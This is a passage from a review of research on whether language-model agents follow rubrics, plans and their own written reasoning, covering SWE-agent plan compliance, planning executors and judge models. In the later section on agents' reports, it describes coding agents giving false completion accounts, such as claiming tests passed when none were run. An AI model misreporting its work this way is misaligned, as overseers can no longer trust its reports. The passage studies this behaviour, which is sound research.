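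In that experiment, the model no longer states a decision and only has to copy a list or a query from a few lines above. A model that can't count would pass, and so would one that would otherwise have ignored the checklist and graded the student's answer directly. The tool prevents both failures, so we can't tell from its success which one was happening before.

Other results are more informative about the cause. The computational explanation fits the RiceChem results well, because the larger models agreed with edited checklists about as often as with their own and made mistakes on both. It fits Qwen3-235B's results on code traces badly, since doubling 7 is easier than running the whole function. For the larger models on AVeriTeC, the most forceful prompt raised F_Strong by 16 to 26 points without helping with the computation. Those models could evidently work out the verdict the checklist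 implied, but without that prompt they often gave more weight to the evidence.

An experimenter could further separate the two explanations by showing the model an edited checklist without the student's answer and asking for the grade. If the model counts correctly without the answer but not with it, the answer must be influencing the grade directly.

Even when a model follows an edit, the input may also affect its decision directly, like the passenger's message in the braking example. Somov and colleagues describe their setup in terms of the front-door criterion, Judea Pearl's method for estimating the effect of X on Y when an unseen factor may influence both. The method requires, among other things, that X affect Y only through the mediator M. Their experiments don't guarantee this condition, because the student's answer or the source code stays in the prompt while the model writes its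 decision. In the code task the condition fails, because a model can't get from y = 7 to 14 without reading in the source code that the function doubles y.

This limits what a high F_Strong would mean. A model could follow every edited rubric in the test and still give a lower grade to an answer with poor spelling, even though no rubric item mentions spelling. The experiments are still valid, because researchers need the front-door criterion only when they can observe M but not change it, and here they change it and observe the result.

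The tool prevents this last kind of bypass at the point of decision, provided that its output is the decision. Poor spelling can still affect which items the model marks true, and the model can still copy the list wrongly. In many agents, the tool's result goes back into the prompt and the model writes the final answer, so the model can report a different number. The experiments avoid this by taking the result directly from the tool.

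### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of this protocol on frontier models. The twelve models are well behind the strongest current systems, and none of them could reason in writing between the structure and the decision. A model that could would probably make fewer counting errors, but it might also be more likely to notice that a checklist contradicts the evidence, so its F_Strong could be higher or lower.

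The nearest evidence comes from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which deleted single steps from the free-form reasoning of 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. On sentiment and mathematics questions, this changed the general-purpose models' answers less than 18 percent of the time. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason, it changed the answer 74 to 88 percent of the time on five of six tasks. The differences between models are again large, but deletion is a weaker test than editing. A model can often reconstruct a missing step from the question, and a model whose answer stays the same after a deletion might still follow an edited step.

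## Coding agents given a plan in their prompt

A coding agent takes dozens of actions, whereas the models in the last section filled in a checklist and then made a single decision. The agent's developers often write a plan into the prompt, but nothing forces it to follow the plan. Because the model doesn't write this plan, researchers can change it and observe how a plan affects the agent purely as context.

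Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, a study also known as *From Plan to Action*, did this with SWE-agent, which lets a language model read, edit and run the code in a software project. The task was to fix problems that users had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a plan with four phases:

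1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
4. Validation: run that test and some new ones on the edited code.

The researchers ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) under eight versions of the plan. One version of the paper reports 16,991 trajectories (records of complete runs), and the accepted version reports 21,120. Most of the runs used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues with tests that check whether a fix works.

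### Scoring a run against the plan

The analysis labels each action with a phase and compares the resulting sequence with the plan in three ways:

phase compliance = planned phases that occur / planned phases

order compliance = planned phases that first occur in the right relative order / planned phases

phase fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + kinds of unplanned phase that occur)

Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product.

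In one run, the agent wrote tests for the bug in steps 1 to 4, before it had looked at the code. It navigated in steps 5 to 7, first patched at step 8 and first validated at step 10. Listed in the plan's order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence among these is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. The run contains all four phases and no others, so the other two measures are 1. Overall compliance is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91, which is high for a run that started with the wrong phase and failed to fix the bug.

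Another agent navigated, patched and submitted its work without any tests. Its phase compliance is 2/4. Its order compliance is also 2/4 by the formula, because a phase that never occurs can't be in the right place. Its overall score is about 0.63. Skipping a phase therefore lowers the score more than misplacing one.

The measures use only the first occurrence of each phase, so an agent that goes through all four phases and then edits the code again without testing it still gets a perfect score. They also count a test as reproduction whether or not it reproduces the bug.

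### How the four models departed from the plan

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added many actions that weren't in the plan. GPT-5 mini also added some, and it usually skipped the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but often skipped or reordered phases, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least of the four models.

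Some of the additions were useful. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, which can show whether a patch has broken something else. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard plan is incomplete, so a low fidelity score doesn't necessarily mean bad work.

GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder issues. On easier ones, where the bug report probably contained enough information to locate the fault, it often went straight from navigation to patching.

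The researchers deleted the plan from the prompt to see how much of this behaviour came from it. Devstral-small still navigated first and mostly followed the standard sequence. Much of its apparent compliance therefore can't be credited to the plan. GPT-5 mini still performed part of the sequence, often without reproducing the issue. The two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched, so the plan had evidently prompted some of their testing, even though they followed it poorly.

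### Whether compliant runs solve more issues

For three of the four models, runs that solved the issue followed the standard plan more closely than runs that did not. The difference was statistically significant for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), but not for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini's successful runs followed the plan less closely than its unsuccessful ones, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.285). These comparisons therefore do not fully support the paper's summary that following the plan helps all the agents.

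Even the significant results don't show that compliance caused success, because an issue's difficulty may affect both. An agent may finish every phase and find the right fix on an easy issue, but get stuck partway through a hard one. Difficulty can also produce the opposite pattern, as with GPT-5 mini, which complied more on the issues it was more likely to fail.

Runs that break down would also produce a correlation between following the plan and fixing the bug, even if following the plan were useless. With some of the altered plans, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly wrote tool calls in the wrong format until the software ended the run. An agent that stops after two steps has neither completed the plan nor fixed the bug.

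### Changing the plan

The altered plans give better evidence about causes, because the model and the issues stay the same and only the prompt changes.

| Version of the plan | Effect on the number of issues solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fell for all four models, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction removed | Fell for all four, including clear drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Validation removed | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3; DeepSeek-R1 did worst |
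| Existing tests added at the start and end | Little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change except for DeepSeek-R1, which fell substantially |
| Patch moved before reproduction | No consistent improvement |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rose for all four |

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug even when the plan omitted that step, so the plan was not enforced. DeepSeek-V3 appeared to obey, with a fidelity of about 0.98, but it also tended to skip reproduction when it had no plan. Agents also overrode the plan's order when it put patching before reproduction.

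The plan still affected models that didn't follow it exactly. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently with the three-phase plan than with no plan, and they lost more solved issues with the incomplete plan. This may be because models interpret a list of three steps as a hint to leave out others.

Adding existing tests at the start may have hurt DeepSeek-V3 because the tests produce long output. Liu and colleagues suggest that this drew the model into fixing the test environment instead of finding the bug. DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls on 413 issues when the plan included a summary phase, which should have been harmless because it comes after the work is done. An edit to a plan can evidently change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the edit's meaning, and R1's results are better evidence of this fragility than of the value of any phase.

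These experiments measure the effect of putting a plan in the prompt, not the effect of following it. The DeepSeek models' performance fell the most without the plan, although they had followed it less than the other models had. Perhaps even a partly followed plan keeps a model on task. To measure the effect of compliance, researchers would have to compare agents made to carry out each phase with agents free to skip it.

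Chance also affects the comparisons, because the same model can solve an issue in one run and fail it in the next. The researchers therefore ran the standard plan three times and checked their findings on the issues that a model had solved every time or never, which were between 287 and 401 of the 500, depending on the model. This reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. A model that solves an issue 80 percent of the time has about an even chance of solving it three times in a row, and it would still fail that issue one time in five under a new plan that made no difference.

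### What the benchmark can support

The public issues in SWE-bench Verified may be in the models' training data. A model that has memorized a fix can succeed without reproducing the issue or validating the patch. Training on successful runs could also teach a model the standard workflow.

The benchmark's tests have faults too. OpenAI, which had led the benchmark's screening, audited 138 issues that models often failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct fixes. Some runs counted as failures may therefore have fixed the bug, which makes any relation between compliance and success harder to interpret.

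Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with training data, to see whether their findings still held. Compliance was 13 percent lower on average across the agents. The DeepSeek models in particular put much of their effort into repeated navigation and patching and never reached validation.

This result is based on only 31 issues. The models solved almost none of the 266 Python issues, so the researchers kept those that at least one model could solve with the standard plan. The drop could mean that models had memorised the workflow for the older benchmark, but harder issues alone could also cause it.

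### Reminders and long contexts

A plan sits near the beginning of the prompt, and a long run adds file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning after it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that is told at the start to run tests after every edit but stops doing so later in a long session, although the instruction is still in the context. The paper's remedy is to insert a short reminder when it is relevant. Reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages, which normally carry the developers' standing instructions. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a second model to track the state of the task and remind the agent of whatever is likely to affect its next decision.

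The SWE-agent experiment used a simpler method, repeating the whole plan every five steps. All four models solved more issues, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably better. The reminders may have helped the other three just by bringing them back to the bug. A control could test this by replacing the plan with an equally long reminder to keep working on the issue.

Fading also can't explain all the departures from the plan. Models most often skipped reproduction, which belongs near the start of a run, when the context is still fairly short. Devstral-small also went through the phases more reliably than the two DeepSeek models, even though its runs were much longer, averaging 179 transitions between actions compared with their 21 and 27. Training seems to explain these differences better, though fading may contribute to missed validation at the end.

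Context length may not be the main reason agents do worse on long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the number of dependent steps from 2 to 32. Each time that number doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36 percent with the ordinary context and by about half with a compressed one. If length were the main problem, compression should have helped. But compression can also remove information the agent needs, and the experiment measured task success, not compliance with a plan.

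### Looking for the plan inside the model

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for a plan's influence in a model's internal computation. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating food and putting it somewhere. Before the second action, a message asked the model to write its own plan.

They then compared two versions of each run:

- Version A contains the request for a plan and the model's reply.
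- Version B leaves out that exchange but replays everything else from A, including the reasoning, the actions and the game's responses.

Just before each action, they recorded the model's hidden state in both versions. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes at a given point in the text. The model may choose a different action in version B, but the researchers discard it and continue with A's, so that the two histories never diverge in any other way. They measured the difference between the hidden states as

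contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast over 80 tasks was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In a smaller Llama model, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. Before the plan, the contrast was practically zero, as it should be for identical histories.

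Mehta and Datta explain why the experiment can't show that the model forgets its plan after one action. The versions differ in length, word position and conversation structure, as well as in whether they contain a plan. In version A, the first action comes right after an exchange about planning, which could change the hidden state whatever the plan contained. Version B also contains traces of the plan in the reasoning it replays. Suppose the plan begins with fetching an apple from the fridge. Once the agent has written that it needs the apple and has opened the fridge, both histories contain that part of the plan, and the contrast shrinks even if the plan is still guiding the agent. A control with an unrelated exchange of the same length would help separate these effects.

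The pattern did not hold in a small test with Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before acting. In that test, the contrast grew over the run to about 0.13.

They also looked at 31 runs in which another model judged that the agent had departed from its plan. In 74 percent of them, the contrast fell below 0.05 before the first departure, by an average of 4.45 steps across the runs. The contrast usually falls quickly anyway, so the drop can't be treated as an early warning without knowing how often the contrast falls just as low in runs that stay on plan.

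A separate experiment tested what happens when software deletes an agent's old messages to save space. The agent completed 56.7 percent of runs with its full history and 22.0 percent when it kept only the standing instructions and the four latest messages. It completed 20.7 percent when it also kept the plan, and 24.7 percent when it was occasionally reminded of the plan. Deleting the messages had also removed the agent's record of what it had seen and done, which a plan can't replace. In another test on 30 tasks, repeatedly inserting the plan text made almost no difference.

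This seems to conflict with the benefit of reminders in SWE-agent. The two settings differ in many ways, including the models, the length of the tasks and who wrote the plan. A reminder may help a coding agent that has started working in an irrelevant folder but do little in a short game where the next step is usually obvious. We can't yet say in general when reminders work.

### When skipping a step is sensible

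Reproducing a bug is good practice, but an incorrect test can mislead an agent. Without a plan, each of the four models solved between 11 and 34 issues that it had failed with the standard plan, or between 4 and 16 after allowing for chance as described above. When Liu and colleagues read these runs, they found that the plan had led the models to write incorrect reproduction tests and then keep changing their patches to pass them. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Some may have remembered the fix from training.

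Models often write incorrect tests. *REAgent* (2026) counted a model's tests as correct if they reproduced the original bug, passed after the official fix was applied and left the project's other behaviour intact. Straightforward generation met this standard only 12.97 percent of the time, while more elaborate methods met it between 23 and 46 percent of the time. Even imperfect tests improved results overall.

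Stronger models may have less need to write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, using a simpler agent that leaves testing to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4 percent of issues and solved 71.8 percent of all issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. The test-writing figures count only new files, so GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in other ways.

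A comparison between models can't show what testing contributes, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt for four of them to encourage or discourage new test files. The agents started or stopped writing tests as requested on 36.8 to 93.2 percent of issues, depending on the model. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, with no significant difference for any model. This seems to conflict with the losses in SWE-agent when the plan omitted the reproduction step. But the models here were stronger, and a prompt that discourages test files may affect an agent differently from a plan with a missing step.

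An agent that skips reproduction on an easy issue may therefore be using its time well. But someone who reads "reproduce the bug, then patch it" in the prompt still can't tell whether the agent will do so. With GPT-5 mini, this depends on the difficulty of the issue, which the plan doesn't mention. The issue is then a bypass, even when it leads to better decisions. A decision tree can also adapt to its input, but through a branch that a reader can find. And if a model mistakes a hard issue for an easy one, it will skip reproduction where it matters most.

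A reader could instead predict behaviour from an agent's record with each instruction. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied instruction files that developers keep in their projects for coding agents, using 6,541 commits (saved changes to the code) by agents in 268 projects. They generated scripts to check whether a commit obeys a given instruction. Agents complied more often than not overall, but compliance was sharply split between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they essentially never followed.

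This makes it fairly predictable whether agents will follow some individual instructions, once somebody has measured them, but it doesn't show that the instructions caused the behaviour. Voria and colleagues suggest rewording some of the instructions that agents ignore and enforcing others by means outside the file.

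## Agents that declare a plan, with and without an enforcing executor

In the SWE-agent experiments, developers wrote the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using plans that language models write for themselves. In one, the plan is only text in the prompt. In the other, ordinary software uses the plan to control the run.

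### Four planning modes and their executors

Oota and colleagues ran each model in three setups:

1. No plan: the model picks one action at a time in a standard loop called ReAct, which alternates reasoning and acting.
2. Plan in the prompt: the model chooses a type of plan and writes one, and the same loop then runs with the plan as extra text.
3. Planning-as-routing: the model names one of four planning modes, and a fixed piece of code starts the executor for that mode.

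The executors pass work to "workers". A worker is the same language model with the usual tools and a prompt for its part of the job.

| Mode | What the model writes | What the executor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | A complete list of steps | Hands out the steps in order and never changes the list |
| Sequential | A short list of steps | Hands out one step, then asks the model whether to continue, revise the rest or finish |
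| Hierarchical | Subgoals, which further calls divide into smaller ones | Goes through the resulting tree in order and gives each smallest piece to a worker |
| Search | Usually three or four competing plans | Tries each from a fresh start, then has a model pick the best attempt using a rubric |

The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They worked on household tasks in ALFWorld, bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, and website tasks in Mind2Web and WebArena. In the SWE-bench tasks, agents could read and edit code but not run tests.

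### How often the generic loop kept to the plan

Oota and colleagues call a mismatch between the declared plan and its execution the "plan declaration–execution gap". To measure it in the second setup, they wrote software that matches planned steps to the agent's actions. A run passes only if it contains every step that the software can score, in the declared order, though the agent may take extra actions in between. If the plan is to take a mug from a countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine, the run can still pass if the agent visits a second countertop on the way, but it fails if the agent skips the cleaning.

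This table shows the percentage of runs that passed:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for three of these benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench.

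Models kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept to 49.6 percent of its plans with four or five steps, but only 4.8 percent of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a run passes only if it contains every step. But if Gemma had the same independent chance of carrying out each step, its pass rate would have fallen only to about 36 percent. DeepSeek's rate fell from 36.7 to 21.4 percent, close to the 23.5 percent given by the same calculation.

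The type of plan may explain part of Gemma's fall. Gemma followed 49.4 percent of its sequential plans, which averaged 4.3 steps, and 0.8 percent of its hierarchical plans, which averaged 10. Plan length and plan type changed together, so these figures can't separate their effects.

The test is also too strict for some plans. A sequential plan is supposed to allow revision, but an agent that sensibly revises one fails the test. A search plan lists alternatives. In one example, a plan for heating a tomato has one path for a tomato in the fridge and another for one on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato in the fridge has no reason to follow the second path.

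People also find this hard to judge. Two annotators who checked 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 percent of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The software's kappa with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. It seems clear that agents often departed from their plans, but the percentages are rough.

### Where the gains in task success came from

The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved. For the last column, Oota and colleagues ran all four modes on every task and took the mode with the highest overall score.

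| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan in prompt | Mode the model declared | Best single mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
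| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 40.4 | 57.7 (search) |

The paper's headline results compare DeepSeek's scores with a plan in the prompt to its scores with the best single mode. On ALFWorld the best mode solved 92 percent of tasks, against 48 percent with the plan in the prompt, and on SWE-bench Verified it solved 44 percent, against 36. When DeepSeek's own declaration determined the executor, it solved 72 percent on ALFWorld and 42 percent on SWE-bench. Still, the declared mode with its executor beat the plan in the prompt in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

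The 44-point gain on ALFWorld reflects changes to both the executor and the mode. With the plan in its prompt, DeepSeek declared the sequential mode for at least 107 of the 134 tasks. When the sequential executor was used on every task, it solved 63.3 percent. The executor may therefore account for about 15 of the 44 points, and most of the rest seems to come from switching to search.

Search does little to enforce a plan. Each worker receives the whole task and one candidate plan, and is told to ignore the plan where it doesn't fit. Within an attempt, search works much like the generic loop with a plan in its prompt. The executor enforces only the separate attempts and the choice among them, so the score of 92 percent is not evidence that agents do better when software makes them follow a plan's steps.

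Search also made 3.35 attempts per task on average, so Oota and colleagues gave the no-plan loop a similar number of chances by running it three times and using the same kind of judge to pick an attempt. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's score from 44.0 to only 52.6 percent. Even a perfect judge would have raised it to only 60.0 percent, far below search. Three independent attempts with a 44 percent chance each would solve about 82 percent of tasks at least once, so the loop evidently kept failing on the same tasks. Search prompts for plans that differ in meaningful ways, such as where to look for an object, which may make its attempts less likely to all fail on the same task.

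Extra attempts explain more of the gain elsewhere. For Qwen on ALFWorld, three attempts reached 66.4 percent with the judge and would have reached 75.8 percent with a perfect judge, while search reached 79.6 percent. On SWE-bench, three judged attempts without a plan did slightly better than search for both DeepSeek and Qwen. Search also requires resetting the environment, which an agent can't do after sending an email or deleting somebody's files.

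On SWE-bench, the hierarchical mode did best, though it makes many more model calls than the generic loop. With DeepSeek, it scored about 8 points higher than a plan in the prompt and about 6 points higher than no plan. Three judged attempts without a plan closed nearly half of that 6-point gap.

No experiment gave the generic loop as much computation as the hierarchical mode used. Oota and colleagues argue that computation alone doesn't explain the gains, because search solved more ALFWorld tasks than the hierarchical mode with fewer tokens for DeepSeek and Qwen. Extra computation could still explain part of the hierarchical mode's advantage over the loop. A useful control would make the same series of calls but tell each worker only to continue with the task.

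### What "enforced by construction" covers

Oota and colleagues didn't run their matching software on the routed runs. They treat the order of steps as guaranteed because the executor records which step it handed out and when. In the predefined mode, the executor does hand out steps in order, so a worker can't receive step 3 before step 2. But the worker still decides what to do with each step.

The predefined and hierarchical prompts call the step "a HINT, not a rigid script". They also give the worker the original task and tell it to ignore the step if the task needs something else. If the step is to take a mug from the countertop but there is no mug there, the worker may open a cabinet instead, and the record will still show that the executor handed out the countertop step. This flexibility is useful in a house where the agent doesn't know in advance where things are. But it means that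 the executor enforces a sequence of prompts rather than actions, and that the worker can use the original task to bypass the plan.

The executors also left many plans unfinished. On ALFWorld, the hierarchical mode completed every planned step in only 30 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the model. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, of which the agent completed an average of 2.0. It finished the whole plan in 0.5 percent of tasks, yet the hierarchical mode was its most successful. Some runs probably hit the action limit, and in others the worker may have fixed the bug early.

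The matching software fails any run with a missing step, so it would presumably have failed nearly all of these SWE-bench runs, but it passed 25.4 percent of DeepSeek's runs in the generic loop. The two measures count steps differently, but the contrast is still a reason not to read the results as 25 percent compliance without an executor and 100 percent with one. Running the same software on both kinds of run would give a fair comparison.

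### Choosing a mode

Models often declared a mode other than the most successful one. On WebArena, DeepSeek solved 46.0 percent of tasks with its declared modes and would have solved 58.0 percent by always using search. The declared modes did worse than the best single mode in 11 of the 12 combinations.

Oota and colleagues tested whether models matched modes to tasks by shuffling each model's declarations among the tasks, keeping the number of times it declared each mode the same. The actual declarations did between 2.5 points worse and 0.9 points better than the shuffled ones, and none was significantly better. Letting the model reason before choosing a mode didn't reliably help. Giving it examples of tasks with their best modes raised success by up to 15.6 points, but usually by much less.

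Matching modes to individual tasks may gain little. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, a perfect choice among the four modes would have solved 95.3 percent of tasks, but a perfect choice among three tries with search alone would have solved 97.8 percent. Results on the other benchmarks were similar. A developer might do better to test the modes in advance and use one for each kind of work.

### Judging adherence with a model

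Matching software needs new rules for every environment, so researchers also use language models to judge whether an agent followed its plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines plan adherence as how closely the agent's actions match each step it planned or replanned. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, reads a record of the run and scores adherence from 0 to 3. A separate judge scores the quality of the plan.

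Jia and colleagues tested the adherence judge on 59 runs by a research agent, in which people had marked 281 errors. Of these, 65 involved a departure from the plan, and the judge caught 89 percent of them. But only 52 percent of the errors it flagged were departures on the human list. Jia and colleagues think the true figure is higher because that list is incomplete. But their accuracy figure matches a count over the 281 listed errors alone. If they counted that way, the false alarms were real errors of other kinds, such as faulty tool calls, which the judge misclassified as departures.

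The judge's overall scores were more reliable. They correlated with human scores at 0.92 and were consistent when the judge scored the same run five times. Such a judge seems good enough to compare agents, but a person should check each departure it flags. The evidence comes from only one kind of agent, because the other agents in the study didn't show their plans. Oota and colleagues used a similar rubric with different judges, but they report a human check only for their matching software.

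### What agents report after dropping a plan

An agent usually finishes by writing a report for the user. The report is also self-generated, so it may not match what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' plans and reports with logs of their tool calls, which the surrounding software records. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects.

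They reduced all three records to six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the plan is "read, write, run" and the log is "read, read, write", the longest shared sequence is "read, write", and the divergence is 1/3.

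In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log, average divergence was 0.36, and agents dropped 27.7 percent of their planned steps. Both numbers are approximate. With such broad types, a plan to run the tests can match any command, which hides some departures from the plan. On the other hand, a language model extracted the plans from the agents' prose, and a manual check found that about a fifth of the extracted steps weren't in the text.

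Dropping a plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. The odds ratio was 1.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.35, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

The reports mentioned 9.4 percent of the agents' actions on average, mostly because they were short. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. When a language model reconstructed the types of action in the log from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is perfect. Reports were about equally uninformative whether or not the agent had kept to its plan.

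Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also conclude that reports drift towards the plan when the agent abandons it. They measured this with a "repair index":

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report

A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. The index rose with divergence (correlation 0.55).

However, part of this relationship follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The repair index therefore can't be positive, whatever the agent writes. More generally, the highest possible value of the index rises with divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this dependence. They could test for real drift by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated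 session and checking whether the correlation is much weaker.

The logs give more direct evidence that some reports are false. One report said that all tests passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said that the agent had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), but the log contained no command that would do so. The study does not show how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check claims against the logs, but it accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims, while a human coder accepted 36, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

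False claims also occur with newer models. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

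In such cases the agent often did some real work but reported a broader outcome than the work established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identifies this gap as the problem and proposes that agents record each established outcome with its evidence and separately list the checks they haven't yet done.

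## Written reasoning and the next action in language-model agents

Many agents write reasoning immediately before each action. This reasoning seems to influence the next action much more than a plan written at the start of the run does. The best evidence comes from experiments that replace the reasoning and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Swapping the reasoning about a locked file

Mouseli and Moayedi gave two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a simulated file system with three log files and a report. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. The first message lists which files are locked. Three times after that, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The full history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out which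 files are locked, but only by combining several messages.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule about locks in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 15.2 percent. When the models reasoned before each command, the rates fell to about 2 and 4 percent, respectively.

To find out whether the commands follow the content of the reasoning, the researchers built pairs of histories that differ in a single fact. One log file starts out locked in the first history and unlocked in the second, and nothing mentions its lock again. The model wrote reasoning for each history. The researchers then put the reasoning from one history into the other and recorded the next command. The table shows how often the agent moved the file:

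| History | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File locked | None | 4 | 9 |
| File locked | From the same history | 0 | 0 |
| File locked | From the unlocked history | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked | None | 18 | 31 |
| File unlocked | From the same history | 45 | 41 |

With the same reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 45 of 114 pairs when given the history the reasoning came from, and in 43 when given the changed history. Changing the history therefore changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs. The command followed the reasoning almost completely, although the prompt with the changed history contained a message that contradicted it. Both counts are low presumably because the agent often had something else to do first.

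When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock in the model's own reasoning, the move changed in just one pair. The command seems to depend on the conclusion or plan that the reasoning reaches, so correcting an agent may take more than fixing a wrong fact in its finished reasoning.

In a harder version, the background job flips the file's lock once before the decision, so the opening message is out of date. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the swap raised this only from 7 to 12 of 303 pairs, and Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that this model behaves differently. But its commands may still have followed the reasoning, because the two sets of reasoning led to similar behaviour. Reasoning from the unlocked version led to 12 moves in either history, and reasoning from the locked version led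 to 7.

Extra text doesn't help by itself. On 400 saved prompts, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 21 of 43 attempts without reasoning, in 27 of 58 with a row of dots as long as its reasoning, and in 3 of 52 with the reasoning itself. Even with an accurate table of every file's lock placed right before the command, the model broke the rule in 32 of 101 attempts. A line of ordinary code that checked the table before each move would have prevented these violations.

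Outdated text can also influence an agent's actions. In one test, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the background job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed its notes. With fresh reasoning and the notes still present, it moved the file in 21 cases. A plan that software keeps in the prompt could mislead an agent in the same way after circumstances change.

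### Preferences that settle halfway through

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a grid world. The agent sees a text map and has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, it reasons in writing. The researchers cut this reasoning off at many points and each time forced the model to choose left, right, up or down. The probabilities of the four moves show which one it preferred at that point.

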